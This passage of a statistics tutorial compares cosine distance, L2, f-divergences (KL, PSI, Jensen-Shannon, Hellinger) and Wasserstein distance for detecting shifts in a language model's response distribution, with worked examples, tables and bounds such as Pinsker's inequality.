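Here p·q is the sum of the products pᵢqᵢ, and ‖p‖ is the length of p, the square root of its summed squares. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, also called their cosine similarity. Vectors that point the same way have a cosine distance of 0, and vectors at right angles have a distance of 1. Probabilities and rates can't be negative, so 1 is their maximum distance. Embeddings can have negative entries, so their cosine distance can reach 2.

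In the running example, the cosine distance is 0.0034 for shift A and 0.0025 for shift B. The two shifts are equal under L2 and total variation, but B is smaller under cosine distance, even though it makes invented tool results five times as common.

### Angles, chords and the triangle inequality

Cosine distance is closely related to L2. If u and v are the two vectors after scaling each to length 1, then

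‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v = 2(1 − u·v)

so cosine distance is half the squared L2 distance between the scaled vectors. As Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, points out, this means that cosine and L2 always rank pairs of length-1 vectors in the same order. The unsquared L2 distance between the scaled vectors is the chordal distance, which Qureshi, Rice and Wolpert (2026), in *Distance-to-Distance Ratio*, use to compare sentences. It is the length of the straight line between two points on a sphere of radius 1, and equals 2 sin(θ/2) for an angle θ.

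Cosine distance breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can never be shorter than the direct route. For example, a model that never refuses, one that refuses half the time and one that always refuses have the vectors (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). The cosine distance from the first to the third is 1, but the two steps through the middle model are 0.293 each and total only 0.586. The angle and the chord both satisfy the inequality. The two 45° angles add up to the direct angle of 90°, and the two chords add up to 1.53, more than the direct chord of 1.41. Van Dongen and Enright (2012), in *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations*, trace the violation to the shape of 1 − cos θ, which curves upward near zero, so splitting a small angle into two parts always lowers the total.

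Cosine distance violates the triangle inequality, which many search indexes rely on to skip candidates. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) warns that without it, their results may be incomplete. In monitoring, the violation makes it easy to underestimate slow drift. If a vector turns by 9° a week in a constant direction, its cosine distance from the previous week is always 0.012. After ten weeks these distances add up to 0.12, but the vector's distance from its starting point is 1. A monitor should therefore also compare each new batch with a fixed reference.

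*Hilbert Exclusion* (2016) notes that "cosine distance" has no unique meaning in the literature on metric spaces, where it sometimes refers to a function of the angle. For one comparison with a properly set threshold, the cosine distance, the chord and the angle all give the same result, because they rise together. The choice among them matters when averaging over prompts, because cosine distance gives a few large shifts more weight than the other two do.

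Correlation distance, 1 minus the Pearson correlation, is a riskier variant of cosine distance. Van Dongen and Enright note that the Pearson correlation is the cosine computed after subtracting each vector's mean from its entries. For a probability vector, this discards more information than its length. If the shares of two response types go from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), the centred vectors are (0.4, −0.4) and (0.1, −0.1), which point the same way, so the correlation distance is 0. Taking the square root of every probability first is much more useful, because the cosine distance then equals the squared Hellinger distance, which is an f-divergence.

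### How cosine weighs a small shift

An approximation for small shifts explains why cosine rates B below A. Let d = q − p be the change, and write a = p·d/‖p‖² and b = ‖d‖²/‖p‖². Then

cosine similarity = (1 + a) / √(1 + 2a + b) = 1 / √(1 + (b − a²)/(1 + a)²)

The second step works because 1 + 2a + b equals (1 + a)² + b − a². When the shift is small, (1 + a)² is close to 1 and 1/√(1 + x) is close to 1 − x/2, which leaves

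cosine distance ≈ ½ ( ‖d‖²/‖p‖² − (p·d)²/‖p‖⁴ )

*Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula to study how removing parts of a language model changes its output.

The first term is the squared L2 distance divided by the squared length of the reference vector, ‖p‖². Common categories determine most of that length. In the running example, direct answers and answers with a caveat supply 97% of ‖p‖². The term divides every category's squared change by ‖p‖², not by the category's own probability, so the fivefold rise of a rare type gets no extra weight.

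Dividing by ‖p‖² corrects for the way L2 shrinks when probability is spread over many categories. Two distributions with no category in common always have a cosine distance of 1. The two shifts that shared an L2 distance of 0.016 have different cosine distances, 0.106 for the shift spread over 1,000 categories and 0.00025 for the shift between two.

The second term subtracts the part of the change that lies along p itself, because such a change only lengthens or shortens the vector. This is where A and B differ:

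| | Shift A | Shift B |
|---|---|---|
| ‖d‖²/‖p‖² | 0.0074 | 0.0074 |
| (p·d)²/‖p‖⁴ | 0.0010 | 0.0030 |
| Half the difference | 0.0032 | 0.0022 |
| Exact cosine distance | 0.0034 | 0.0025 |

Both shifts shorten the vector because they reduce its largest entry, direct answers. In shift A, growth in the second-largest entry offsets some of this, and the length falls from 0.659 to 0.640. In shift B, invented tool results are too rare to offset much, and the length falls to 0.625. Cosine distance ignores more of shift B because more of that shift is a change in length. But a shorter probability vector means a more even distribution, which is a real change in behaviour.

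Cosine does not always rate the growth of a rare category lower. If an amount δ moves from category i to category j, the formula becomes

cosine distance ≈ (δ²/‖p‖²) × (1 − (pᵢ − pⱼ)²/(2‖p‖²))

The discount depends on the gap between the two categories' probabilities. It is large in shift B because probability moves from the most common type to the rarest. Taking the same 0.04 from clarifying questions, whose share is 0.10, would give a cosine distance of 0.0035 if it went to answers with a caveat and 0.0037 if it went to invented tool results. This would reverse the order of the two shifts, even though invented results would grow by the same amount as before.

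The small weight of rare categories is clearest when changes are measured proportionally. He and colleagues show that, on a logarithmic scale, cosine weights each category's change by pᵢ², while the KL divergence weights it by pᵢ. When the weights are scaled to sum to 1, invented tool results have a weight of 0.0002 under cosine and 0.01 under KL, and direct answers have a weight of 0.83 under cosine and 0.60 under KL.

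### When every rate rises together

Two probability vectors have a cosine distance of 0 only if they are equal, because one must be a multiple of the other, and since both sum to 1, that multiple must be 1. Feature rates don't have to sum to 1, so two different feature-rate vectors can have a cosine distance of 0. For example, if a model refuses, apologises and cites a law at rates of (0.30, 0.10, 0.02), and all three rates double, the L2 distance between the old and new vectors is 0.32, but the cosine distance is 0.

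Cosine distance also gives much less weight to changes that mainly affect the vector's length. If only the refusal rate doubles, from 0.30 to 0.60, the L2 distance is 0.30 and the cosine distance is 0.013. If only the citation rate rises, from 0.02 to 0.10, the L2 distance is 0.08 and the cosine distance is 0.029. The second change is more than twice as large by cosine distance because refusals already dominated the vector, so doubling them barely changes its direction. With a single feature, the cosine distance between two nonzero rates is always 0. If no feature occurs in a batch, the distance is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

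Ignoring the overall level is useful when it depends on how the data were collected. Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, repeatedly sampled posts from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and compared the counts of the 200 most frequent words in consecutive samples. Most samples had 750 posts, but six had 300 or fewer. A sample with half as many posts has roughly half as many of each word, which would produce a large L2 distance between the counts even if the agents wrote as before. Cosine distance removes this effect, but not the extra noise in the smaller sample.

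An LLM judge can create a similar problem. If it has no false positives but its sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.6 for every feature, all the measured rates fall by a third and the cosine distance stays at 0. The distance would also stay at 0 if the model actually reduced every behaviour by a third. When the features are kinds of misbehaviour, the analyst probably most wants to detect a rise across all of them, so cosine alone is a poor choice.

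An exact identity separates the two kinds of change:

‖p − q‖² = (‖p‖ − ‖q‖)² + 2‖p‖‖q‖ × cosine distance

The first part measures the change in length, and the second measures the change in direction. When all three rates double, the first part accounts for the whole squared L2 distance of 0.10. Reporting both parts shows whether a model exhibits every behaviour more often or has changed its mix of behaviours.

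### A small cosine distance can be a large shift

For small shifts, cosine distance grows quadratically with the size of the shift, while L2 distance grows linearly. Halving shift A from 0.04 to 0.02 halves the L2 distance, from 0.057 to 0.028, but reduces the cosine distance to about a quarter, from 0.0034 to 0.0008.

Comparing the raw values therefore does not show which measure is more sensitive. The L2 distance of shift A is 17 times its cosine distance, but it is also 18 times its own square, even though a test based on L2 makes exactly the same decisions as one based on squared L2. The smaller values also have less noise. With 200 responses per batch, the plug-in cosine distance averages about 0.005 without a shift and about 0.009 with shift A, while L2 rises from 0.075 to 0.095. The relative rise is larger for cosine, but squaring the L2 values would remove most of that difference.

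A fair comparison sets both measures to the same false-alarm rate and then compares their power, which is the rate at which they detect shifts that occurred. Squaring a distance or converting it to an angle changes neither rate, as long as the threshold is converted the same way.

Qureshi and colleagues' experiment shows how easily a measure's scale can affect how its results are interpreted. They took 500 excerpts from two books, replaced one word in each with either a synonym or a random word, and measured the gap between the two sets of similarity scores. For cosine between averaged embeddings, the gap was 0.00006, which they read as almost no sensitivity to the change in meaning. For their own measure, a ratio of chordal distances before and after the model processes the text, it was 0.62. They state that such gaps are not comparable across measures. Even on its own, the small gap for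 cosine is not evidence against it, because changing one word in a passage of about 45 barely moves the average, and cosine then squares that small movement. The overlap they observed between the two sets of cosine scores is better evidence, because it does not depend on the scale. A direct test would count how often the random word lowered the similarity more than the synonym did in the same excerpt.

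The same change can also look small or large depending on which vectors are compared. He et al. removed single layers from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and compared the model's internal representations and next-token probabilities with the originals. Except for the first and last layers, the internal representations kept a high cosine similarity, while the similarity of the probabilities fluctuated substantially. An analyst who looked only at the internal representations could conclude that the model had hardly changed.

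### Cosine between mean embeddings

When responses have no natural categories, analysts often compare the mean embeddings of two batches. *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (2025) lists this as a standard drift check in data-quality tools, with cosine among the available measures and a user-set threshold. Kopteva defines drift as the cosine distance between the mean embeddings of consecutive samples. *Quantifying the Reproducibility of Astrophysical Methods with Large Language Models* (Lin and Sie, 2026) uses Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare distributions over clusters of algorithms, and cosine distance where there are too few samples to form a distribution.

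The main difficulty is that embeddings often share a large component that has little to do with a particular text's content. Suppose a mean embedding changes from (10, 2, 0) to (10, 2, 1), where the first entry is the same for nearly all texts. The cosine distance is 0.005. Without the first entry it would be 0.11, about 22 times as large. The L2 distance is 1 in both cases because the first entry cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other.

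Such components are common, and their size varies greatly between encoders, the models that produce embeddings. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) reports that random pairs of Reddit comments had an average cosine similarity of 0.924 with DeBERTa-v3, 0.520 with BGE and 0.111 with mpnet. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026), random sentences averaged 0.996 with GPT-2. In *The False Resonance* (2026), a study of speech emotion embeddings, random pairs scored between 0.92 and 0.98. A threshold of 0.05 might therefore be far too high for one encoder and far too low for another.

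The shared component can also vary with irrelevant properties of the text, such as its length. When Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths, the comments' average cosine similarity under DeBERTa rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. An earlier analysis by Liu had found that conservative comments on Reddit became more alike after late 2022, while liberal ones changed far less. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, the replacements reproduced 81% of that difference between the groups. Comparing only comments of similar length removed the evidence for the difference.

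Centring, which subtracts an average embedding before computing the cosine, is the usual remedy for a shared component. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), it lowered the average cosine similarity between cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002 for a language model's internal activity. However, subtracting the joint mean of two batches from both batch means always leaves two vectors pointing in opposite directions, so their cosine distance is 2 whatever the size of the shift. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves the general version, in which K vectors that have equal length after centring on their own mean have an average cosine similarity of −1/(K − 1). Kopteva found an example in real data, where the centred means of new, older and oldest posts were 120° apart on average. The formula gives this angle for K = 3, so it was no evidence that the three groups differed in meaning.

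Subtracting a mean taken from separate historical data avoids this problem but can create another. If the reference batch is typical of that history, its centred mean is close to zero, and sampling noise largely determines its direction. Liu and Shu found that rescaling short centred vectors can reverse a real effect. They reanalysed 293 short stories from an experiment on AI-assisted writing. In the original analysis, stories by writers who saw one AI-generated idea resembled each other more than stories written without AI did. After centring and rescaling to length 1, the AI-assisted stories appeared less similar to each other under all three encoders. These stories lay closer to the overall mean, so their centred vectors were shorter, and rescaling enlarged the small differences between them. The squared L2 distance from each story to its group's mean, which needs no centring, recovered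 the original effect.

L2 cancels a component that is constant across texts, but not one that varies strongly from text to text. Parupudi tested 19 encoders by comparing similarity scores with labels for pairs of sentences. In nine of them, a few directions held a large share of the variation between texts. Cosine agreed poorly with the labels for these encoders, and L2 did slightly worse. Removing the ten most variable directions raised cosine's average rank correlation with the labels from 0.324 to 0.417. On the other ten encoders, the same step lowered it by 0.014 because those directions carried useful information.

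Comparing means by cosine can also miss a loss of variety, because it ignores the length of the mean. Liu and Shu show that for embeddings of length 1, the squared length of the mean is approximately the average cosine similarity within the batch. Suppose a model's answers initially lie 60° to either side of some direction, and later only 20° to either side. Both means point in that direction, but the length of the mean rises from 0.50 to 0.94 as the answers become much more alike. The cosine distance between the means is 0, while the L2 distance is 0.44.

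### Are the angles between learned embeddings meaningful?

A more basic objection is that training may leave the angles between embeddings undetermined. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) raise it in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*. They study recommender systems that represent each user and item by a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine similarity is 0. Multiplying the first entry of every item vector by 10 and dividing the first entry of every user vector by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. But the item vectors become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine similarity rises to 0.98.

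This freedom depends on how training penalizes large values. If the penalty applies only to the product of the user and item matrices, every such rescaling is an equally good solution. In one special case, a permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine similarity of 0. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, the similarities are unique, but Steck and colleagues note that they may not be the best measure of meaning. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, where different layers may have different penalties. They suggest remedies such as training the model directly on cosine similarity and computing similarities in the original data space.

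Bouhsine replies that the problem comes from the training, not from cosine. Many modern text encoders scale their vectors to length 1 during training, and arbitrary stretching would usually break that constraint. Bouhsine agrees that scaling vectors to length 1 only after training does not help, because the stretching has already changed their directions. Bouhsine also notes that stretching can make L2 distances meaningless, so the objection is no reason to prefer L2.

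Bouhsine's proof that the constraint removes all the freedom has a gap, because stretching one entry can offset shrinking another. For example, the vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) can become (0.87, 0.50) and (0.87, −0.50). Both still have length 1, but their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.5. However, this offsetting works only if every vector in the collection satisfies the same equation, which is very unlikely for thousands of varied texts.

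*Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) reports a different distortion, related to word frequency. Among uses of words with the same meaning, cosine similarity was about 0.01 lower for each doubling of a word's frequency. A change in vocabulary could therefore affect the similarities even if the meaning stayed the same.

These objections matter less for detecting a shift than for judging whether two texts mean the same thing. If both batches pass through the same encoder, arbitrary stretching cannot make two identical distributions differ. It does make some real changes easier to detect than others, because a stretched entry counts for more. If the encoder changes between batches, even an unchanged model can appear to have shifted, so the analyst should keep the original texts and embed both batches again with the same version.

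## Divergences that weigh a change against the size of the category

L2 distance, total variation and cosine distance don't measure a change relative to the category's share, and none of them is larger for shift B than for shift A. An f-divergence uses the ratio of a category's two probabilities, which is 1.16 for answers with a caveat in shift A and 5 for invented tool results in shift B.

### Measures built from ratios

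An f-divergence applies a function f to the ratio in each category and averages the results, weighted by the reference probabilities:

f-divergence = Σ pᵢ f(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The function f must be convex, meaning its graph never bends downward, and f(1) must be 0. These conditions guarantee that the total is never negative. Ali and Silvey, Csiszár, and Morimoto introduced the family independently in the early 1960s (Sason, 2018, *On f-Divergences*). Total variation belongs to the family, with f(t) = ½|t − 1|. The table lists five other members, where ln is the natural logarithm and m is the average of p and q.

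| Measure | Formula | Upper limit | Symmetric? | Metric? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ | none | no | no |
| KL(p‖q) | Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) | none | no | no |
| PSI | Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) | none | yes | no |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m) | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 | yes | only its square root |
| Squared Hellinger | ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² | 1 | yes | only its square root, the Hellinger distance |

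KL(q‖p), with the two distributions swapped, measures the average evidence for q over p in one response from the shifted model. It is 0.042 for shift B, so the natural log of the likelihood ratio for 100 such responses averages 4.2, which corresponds to odds of about 66 to 1 in favour of q. For shift A the odds are only 1.6 to 1.

Ba (2026) explains in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* that KL(q‖p) is suited to detecting behaviour that newly appears, and KL(p‖q) to detecting behaviour that disappears. Ba also uses KL(q‖p) by default because it measures how surprising the new data are under the reference distribution, as the standard likelihood-ratio test does, and because most monitoring is meant to detect whether the data have moved away from what the model was trained on.

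The population stability index (PSI) avoids the choice of direction by adding the two directions together. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2025) shows that PSI is what statisticians call the Jeffreys divergence. Banks use it to monitor models that predict loan defaults. If a model predicts defaults over 12 months, a bank has to wait a year to check the predictions, but it can check immediately whether its current customers still resemble those whose data was used to build the model (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*).

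A metric has to be symmetric and satisfy the triangle inequality. Neither PSI nor its square root satisfies the triangle inequality. If a refusal rate rises from 0.01% to 5% and then to 50%, the square root of PSI is 0.56 for the first step and 1.15 for the second, a total of 1.71, but it is 2.15 when the first and last rates are compared directly. Briët and Harremoës (2008), in *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, credit Endres and Schindelin with the proof that the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is a metric. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) notes that the divergence itself is not a metric. It is 0.693 between a model that never refuses and one that always refuses, but the two steps through a model that refuses half the time add up to only 0.43.

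Published values are comparable only if they use the same constant factors and logarithm base. In *f-Divergence Inequalities*, Sason and Verdú (2015) omit the factors of 1/2 from the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which doubles every value. With those factors included, its maximum is 1 for base-2 logarithms and 0.693 for natural logarithms.

### The common form for small shifts

Let dᵢ = qᵢ − pᵢ be the change in category i, so that the ratio qᵢ/pᵢ equals 1 + dᵢ/pᵢ. If f is smooth and every relative change dᵢ/pᵢ is small, then

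f(1 + dᵢ/pᵢ) ≈ f′(1) dᵢ/pᵢ + ½ f″(1) dᵢ²/pᵢ²

Multiplying by pᵢ and adding up the categories gives

f-divergence ≈ f′(1) Σ dᵢ + ½ f″(1) Σ dᵢ²/pᵢ

The first sum is zero because p and q both sum to 1. Feature rates need not have equal sums, so this term can remain and make their KL divergence negative. For probability vectors, only the second term is left, and its sum is the chi-squared divergence. Sason proves that this approximation becomes exact as the largest relative change goes to zero. Total variation is an exception because its f has a corner at 1, so f″(1) does not exist.

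Squared L2 is Σ dᵢ², without the division by pᵢ, so a change of 0.04 counts the same in every category. In the small-shift form, the same change counts 60 times as much for invented tool results, whose share is 0.01, as for direct answers, whose share is 0.60.

| Measure | Small-shift form | Shift A | Shift B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 | Σ d² | 0.0032 | 0.0032 | 1 |
| Chi-squared | Σ d²/p | 0.009 | 0.163 | 18 |
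| KL(p‖q) | ½ Σ d²/p | 0.0043 | 0.0253 | 5.9 |
| PSI | Σ d²/p | 0.0087 | 0.0671 | 7.7 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ⅛ Σ d²/p | 0.0011 | 0.0076 | 7.0 |
| Hellinger distance | √(⅛ Σ d²/p) | 0.033 | 0.089 | 2.7 |

Every f-divergence in the table is much larger for B than for A, while cosine gives the opposite order. The B-to-A ratio is lower for Hellinger distance only because that distance is a square root. For squared Hellinger, the ratio is 7.3, close to the ratios for PSI and Jensen-Shannon.

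Jensen-Shannon gives smaller values than PSI, but this has little to do with sensitivity. For small shifts, its value is about one eighth of PSI, so an alarm threshold one eighth as high gives nearly the same decisions. Sudjianto and Burakov recommend PSI for monitoring on the grounds that Jensen-Shannon gives up sensitivity in exchange for its upper limit, but for small shifts any such loss is slight.

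### When a rare category multiplies

The small-shift form overestimates KL, PSI, Jensen-Shannon and squared Hellinger by 4% to 6% for shift A and by a factor of 2.4 to 3.2 for shift B. The error is larger for shift B because the form assumes small relative changes, and shift B includes a fivefold increase.

*Divergence Inequalities with Applications in Ergodic Theory* (2024) bounds f-divergences by multiples of chi-squared that depend on the range of the ratios and on f″. For KL(p‖q), f″(t) is 1/t². The ratios in shift A run from 0.93 to 1.16, so KL must lie between 0.37 and 0.57 times chi-squared. In shift B the highest ratio is 5, which lowers the lower bound to 0.02 times chi-squared, so KL and chi-squared can differ much more.

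The next table compares how much a single category contributes to each measure per unit of reference probability. Each measure is multiplied by a constant so that all of them agree for tiny changes. For KL, the table uses f(t) = t − 1 − ln t, which gives the same total as −ln t but makes every category's contribution nonnegative.

| Test share divided by reference share | Chi-squared | PSI | 2 × KL(p‖q) | 8 × Jensen-Shannon | 8 × squared Hellinger |
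|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | infinite | 2.8 | 4 |
| 1.16 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 16 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| 50 | 2,401 | 192 | 90 | 122 | 147 |

Chi-squared grows with the square of the ratio of a category's new share to its old share, so one rare category that becomes much more common can account for nearly the whole value. In shift B, invented tool results account for 98% of chi-squared. PSI grows only slightly faster than the ratio, and the other three grow in proportion to the ratio once it is large. A category that disappears adds only its former share to chi-squared, but it makes KL(p‖q) and PSI infinite.

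### Hellinger distance as L2 on square roots

Hellinger distance is the L2 distance between the square roots of two probability vectors, divided by √2. An analyst can therefore take the square root of every probability and use any software that works with L2 distances. The square-root vectors have length 1 because their squared entries are the probabilities, which sum to 1.

Taking square roots of the shares solves much of L2's problem with rare categories. In a batch of 1,000 responses, the standard error of the observed share is 0.0155 for direct answers and 0.0031 for invented tool results, so the common category is five times as noisy. After taking square roots, the standard errors are about 0.010 and 0.016. A change of d in a share p moves its square root by about d/(2√p), so the same change has a larger effect when the category is rare, and noise in the direct answers no longer hides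 a change in the invented results.

### Empty categories and smoothing

If 1% of responses contain an invented tool result, a reference batch of 200 responses has a 13% chance of containing none, and a batch of 20 responses to one prompt has an 82% chance. When one batch has none and the other has at least one, the plug-in PSI is infinite. KL(q‖p) and chi-squared are also infinite if the reference batch is the one with none. One prompt with an infinite value makes the average over all prompts infinite.

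Ba describes two common remedies as unsatisfactory: setting the infinite term to zero, and merging categories until none is empty. Many analysts instead smooth the data by adding a small constant to every count before calculating the shares. Suppose the reference batch contains 122, 50, 20, 8 and 0 responses of the five types, and the test batch contains 112, 50, 20, 8 and 10. The PSI then depends mostly on the remedy:

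| Treatment of the empty category | PSI |
|---|---|
| Set its term to zero | 0.004 |
| Merge it with refusals | 0.045 |
| Add 1 to every count | 0.121 |
| Add 0.5 to every count | 0.155 |
| Add 0.01 to every count | 0.350 |
| Add 0.0001 to every count | 0.580 |

The test shares match shift B exactly, so the true PSI is 0.067. Once the constant is small, each further tenfold reduction adds about 0.05 × ln 10 ≈ 0.115 to the PSI, so the smallest constants have the largest effect. Reducing the constant from 1 to 0.01 moves the result from "moderate" to "significant" on the industry scale that Ba quotes.

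Setting the term to zero discards the only strong evidence of a shift. Merging categories discards less, but it still lowers each of the five measures in the first table unless the merged categories have the same ratio. Merging can never increase an f-divergence. With the true probabilities of shift B, merging refusals with invented results lowers PSI from 0.067 to 0.026.

Smoothing with a constant of 0.5 or 1 is reasonable when there are few categories. With 1,000 categories, adding 1 to each count would put 1,000 imaginary responses into a batch of 200 real ones and make almost any two batches look alike. The analyst should choose the constant before seeing the data, report it and use it for every comparison.

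Jensen-Shannon divergence needs no smoothing, because it compares each batch with the average of the two, which is above zero for every category that appears in either batch. Ba therefore recommends it when some categories are small. For the counts above, the divergence is 0.018, and adding 1 to every count lowers it only to 0.012. Both values are well above the true value of 0.0076, because an observed zero exaggerates the change under any of these measures.

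Credit scoring often avoids starting with rare categories because, as du Pisanie and colleagues note, lenders often divide predicted default risks into groups of similar size. Grouping refusals and invented tool results this way would lose the distinction between them.

Sudjianto and Burakov warn that rare groups can make PSI explode even after modest shifts. Their example is an income bracket whose share of bad borrowers rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, while its share of good borrowers falls from 10% to 8%. But when PSI compares each kind of borrower before and after the shift, the bracket adds only (0.005 − 0.001) × ln 5 ≈ 0.006 for the bad borrowers and 0.004 for the good ones, both below the 0.02 they give as the limit for a stable population. A modest shift makes PSI explode only when a share is at or extremely close to zero.

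### Rare categories bring noise

Even without empty categories, a small count in the denominator makes the result unstable. Suppose the share of invented tool results is 0.05 in the test batch, and the reference batch has 200 responses. The number of invented results in the reference batch then has a large effect on what this category contributes:

| Invented results among 200 reference responses | Chi-squared | PSI | Jensen-Shannon |
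|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.104 | 0.011 |
| 2 (the expected number) | 0.160 | 0.064 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.003 |

A chance difference of one or two responses changes the chi-squared contribution by a factor of nine and the other two contributions by a factor of less than four.

Dividing by pᵢ also changes where the noise comes from. If the analyst knows the true pᵢ and uses them as denominators, the expected chi-squared value without a shift is

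Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(1/n + 1/m) / pᵢ = (k − 1)(1/n + 1/m)

for k categories and batches of n and m responses. With 200 responses per batch and five categories, this noise level is 0.04. Invented tool results supply 25% of it, compared with 2% of the noise in squared L2. Shift B has a chi-squared value four times the noise level, while its squared L2 is only 57% of the corresponding noise level. For shift A, chi-squared does worse than L2, with a value of 23% of the noise level instead of 57%. The extra weight on rare categories is only useful if the shift affects them.

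Splitting a rare category raises the noise further. If the analyst splits invented tool results into 20 subtypes, the number of categories rises from 5 to 24 and the noise level rises from 0.04 to 0.23. If every subtype becomes five times as common, the true chi-squared value of shift B stays at 0.163, which is now below the noise level.

### Converting one measure into another

Total variation is the easiest measure to interpret, so inequalities that convert other measures into it are useful. Pinsker's inequality is

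total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

Pinsker's inequality limits total variation, the largest change in any event's probability, to at most √(KL/2). It holds for both directions of KL, so the smaller one gives the better bound. If KL is 0.02, no event's probability can have changed by more than 10 percentage points. PSI is the sum of the two directions, so the smaller is at most half of PSI, and total variation is at most ½√PSI. A PSI of 0.10 limits the change in any event's probability to 16 percentage points.

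Pinsker's inequality also gives a minimum number of responses for any test. The KL divergences of independent responses add up, so n responses have n times the KL of one. A test with a false-alarm rate of 0.05 and a power of 0.80 needs a total variation of at least 0.75 between the two possible distributions of the whole batch, so n × KL must be at least 2 × 0.75² = 1.125. For shift A, whose smaller KL is 0.0043, n must be at least 263, even if the analyst knows the reference distribution exactly. For shift B the minimum is 45. A real test may need considerably more.

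When KL is large, Pinsker's inequality becomes useless. As *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) points out, it gives no information once KL reaches 2, because the bound is then at least 1. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality always stays below 1 for finite KL:

total variation ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

According to Sason, the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality gives a better bound than Pinsker's inequality when KL exceeds 1.594. A stricter test for shift A, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 and a power of 0.99, needs a total variation of at least 0.98. Pinsker's inequality implies that this requires at least 448 responses, but Bretagnolle-Huber raises the minimum to 753.

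Neither inequality has a general converse. Sason and Verdú note that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation and still have an arbitrarily large KL divergence. For example, if a behaviour with a probability of one in a million disappears completely, the total variation is one in a million, but KL(p‖q) is infinite.

Hellinger distance, H, bounds total variation from both sides:

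H² ≤ total variation ≤ H √(2 − H²)

A Hellinger distance of 0.30 means that between 9% and 41% of the probability has moved. The range is wide because a moderate change in common categories can give the same Hellinger distance as a small change in rare ones. For shift B, with H = 0.089, the bounds on total variation are 0.008 and 0.126, and the true value is 0.04.

### Where Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger stop growing

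Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger distance stay finite because each category's contribution is limited. A response type that was absent before and now has a share of 0.05 adds 0.05 × ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.017 to Jensen-Shannon and 0.025 to squared Hellinger. Both measures reach their maximum when p and q have no category in common.

The growth slows well before that point. If there are only two response types and their shares switch from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.01, 0.99), Jensen-Shannon is 0.637 and PSI is 9.0. If the shares switch from (0.999, 0.001) to (0.001, 0.999) instead, Jensen-Shannon is 8% higher, at 0.685, and PSI is 53% higher, at 13.8. PSI's extra growth is hard to use because a type with a share of 0.001 would usually be absent from a batch of 100 responses, so the result would depend on the smoothing constant.

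A distance near its maximum is not a problem for an alarm if the noise level is low, but the noise level can also reach the maximum. If every distinct completion is its own category and no completion occurs twice, two batches from the same unchanged model have a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.693 and a Hellinger distance of 1, the maximum for each. The analyst then needs coarser categories or a different kind of distance.

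Saturation also makes large shifts hard to compare. Suppose an analyst groups responses by length in steps of 100 words, and every reference response has fewer than 100 words. If all later responses have between 100 and 199 words, Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.693 and Hellinger distance is 1. Both values are the same if the later responses have between 900 and 999 words, because f-divergences ignore how far apart the groups are.

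## Distances that use how similar the categories are

The measures so far all treat categories as unrelated. Reordering the categories in the same way in both vectors doesn't change the L2 distance, the cosine distance or any f-divergence. This suits response types with no natural order, but it discards information when the categories form a scale.

Suppose a judge rates every response on a five-point scale: very safe, safe, borderline, unsafe and dangerous. In the reference batch, 40% of responses are rated very safe and 15% get each of the other four ratings. One shift moves 10 percentage points from "very safe" to "safe", and another moves the same amount from "very safe" to "dangerous".

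| Measure | One step, to "safe" | Four steps, to "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Cosine distance | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| PSI | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Energy distance | 0.02 | 0.08 |

PSI is the same for both shifts because "safe" and "dangerous" start with equal shares. Only the last two measures reflect that the second shift is worse.

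### Wasserstein-1

The Wasserstein-1 distance, or earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. On a scale with steps of 1, it equals the area between the two cumulative distributions:

Wasserstein-1 = Σ |Fᵢ − Gᵢ|

Fᵢ is the share of reference responses with rating i or lower, and Gᵢ is the same share in the test batch. The values of F are 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 and 1. The one-step shift changes only the first value, by 0.10. The four-step shift lowers each of the first four values by 0.10, for a total change of 0.40.

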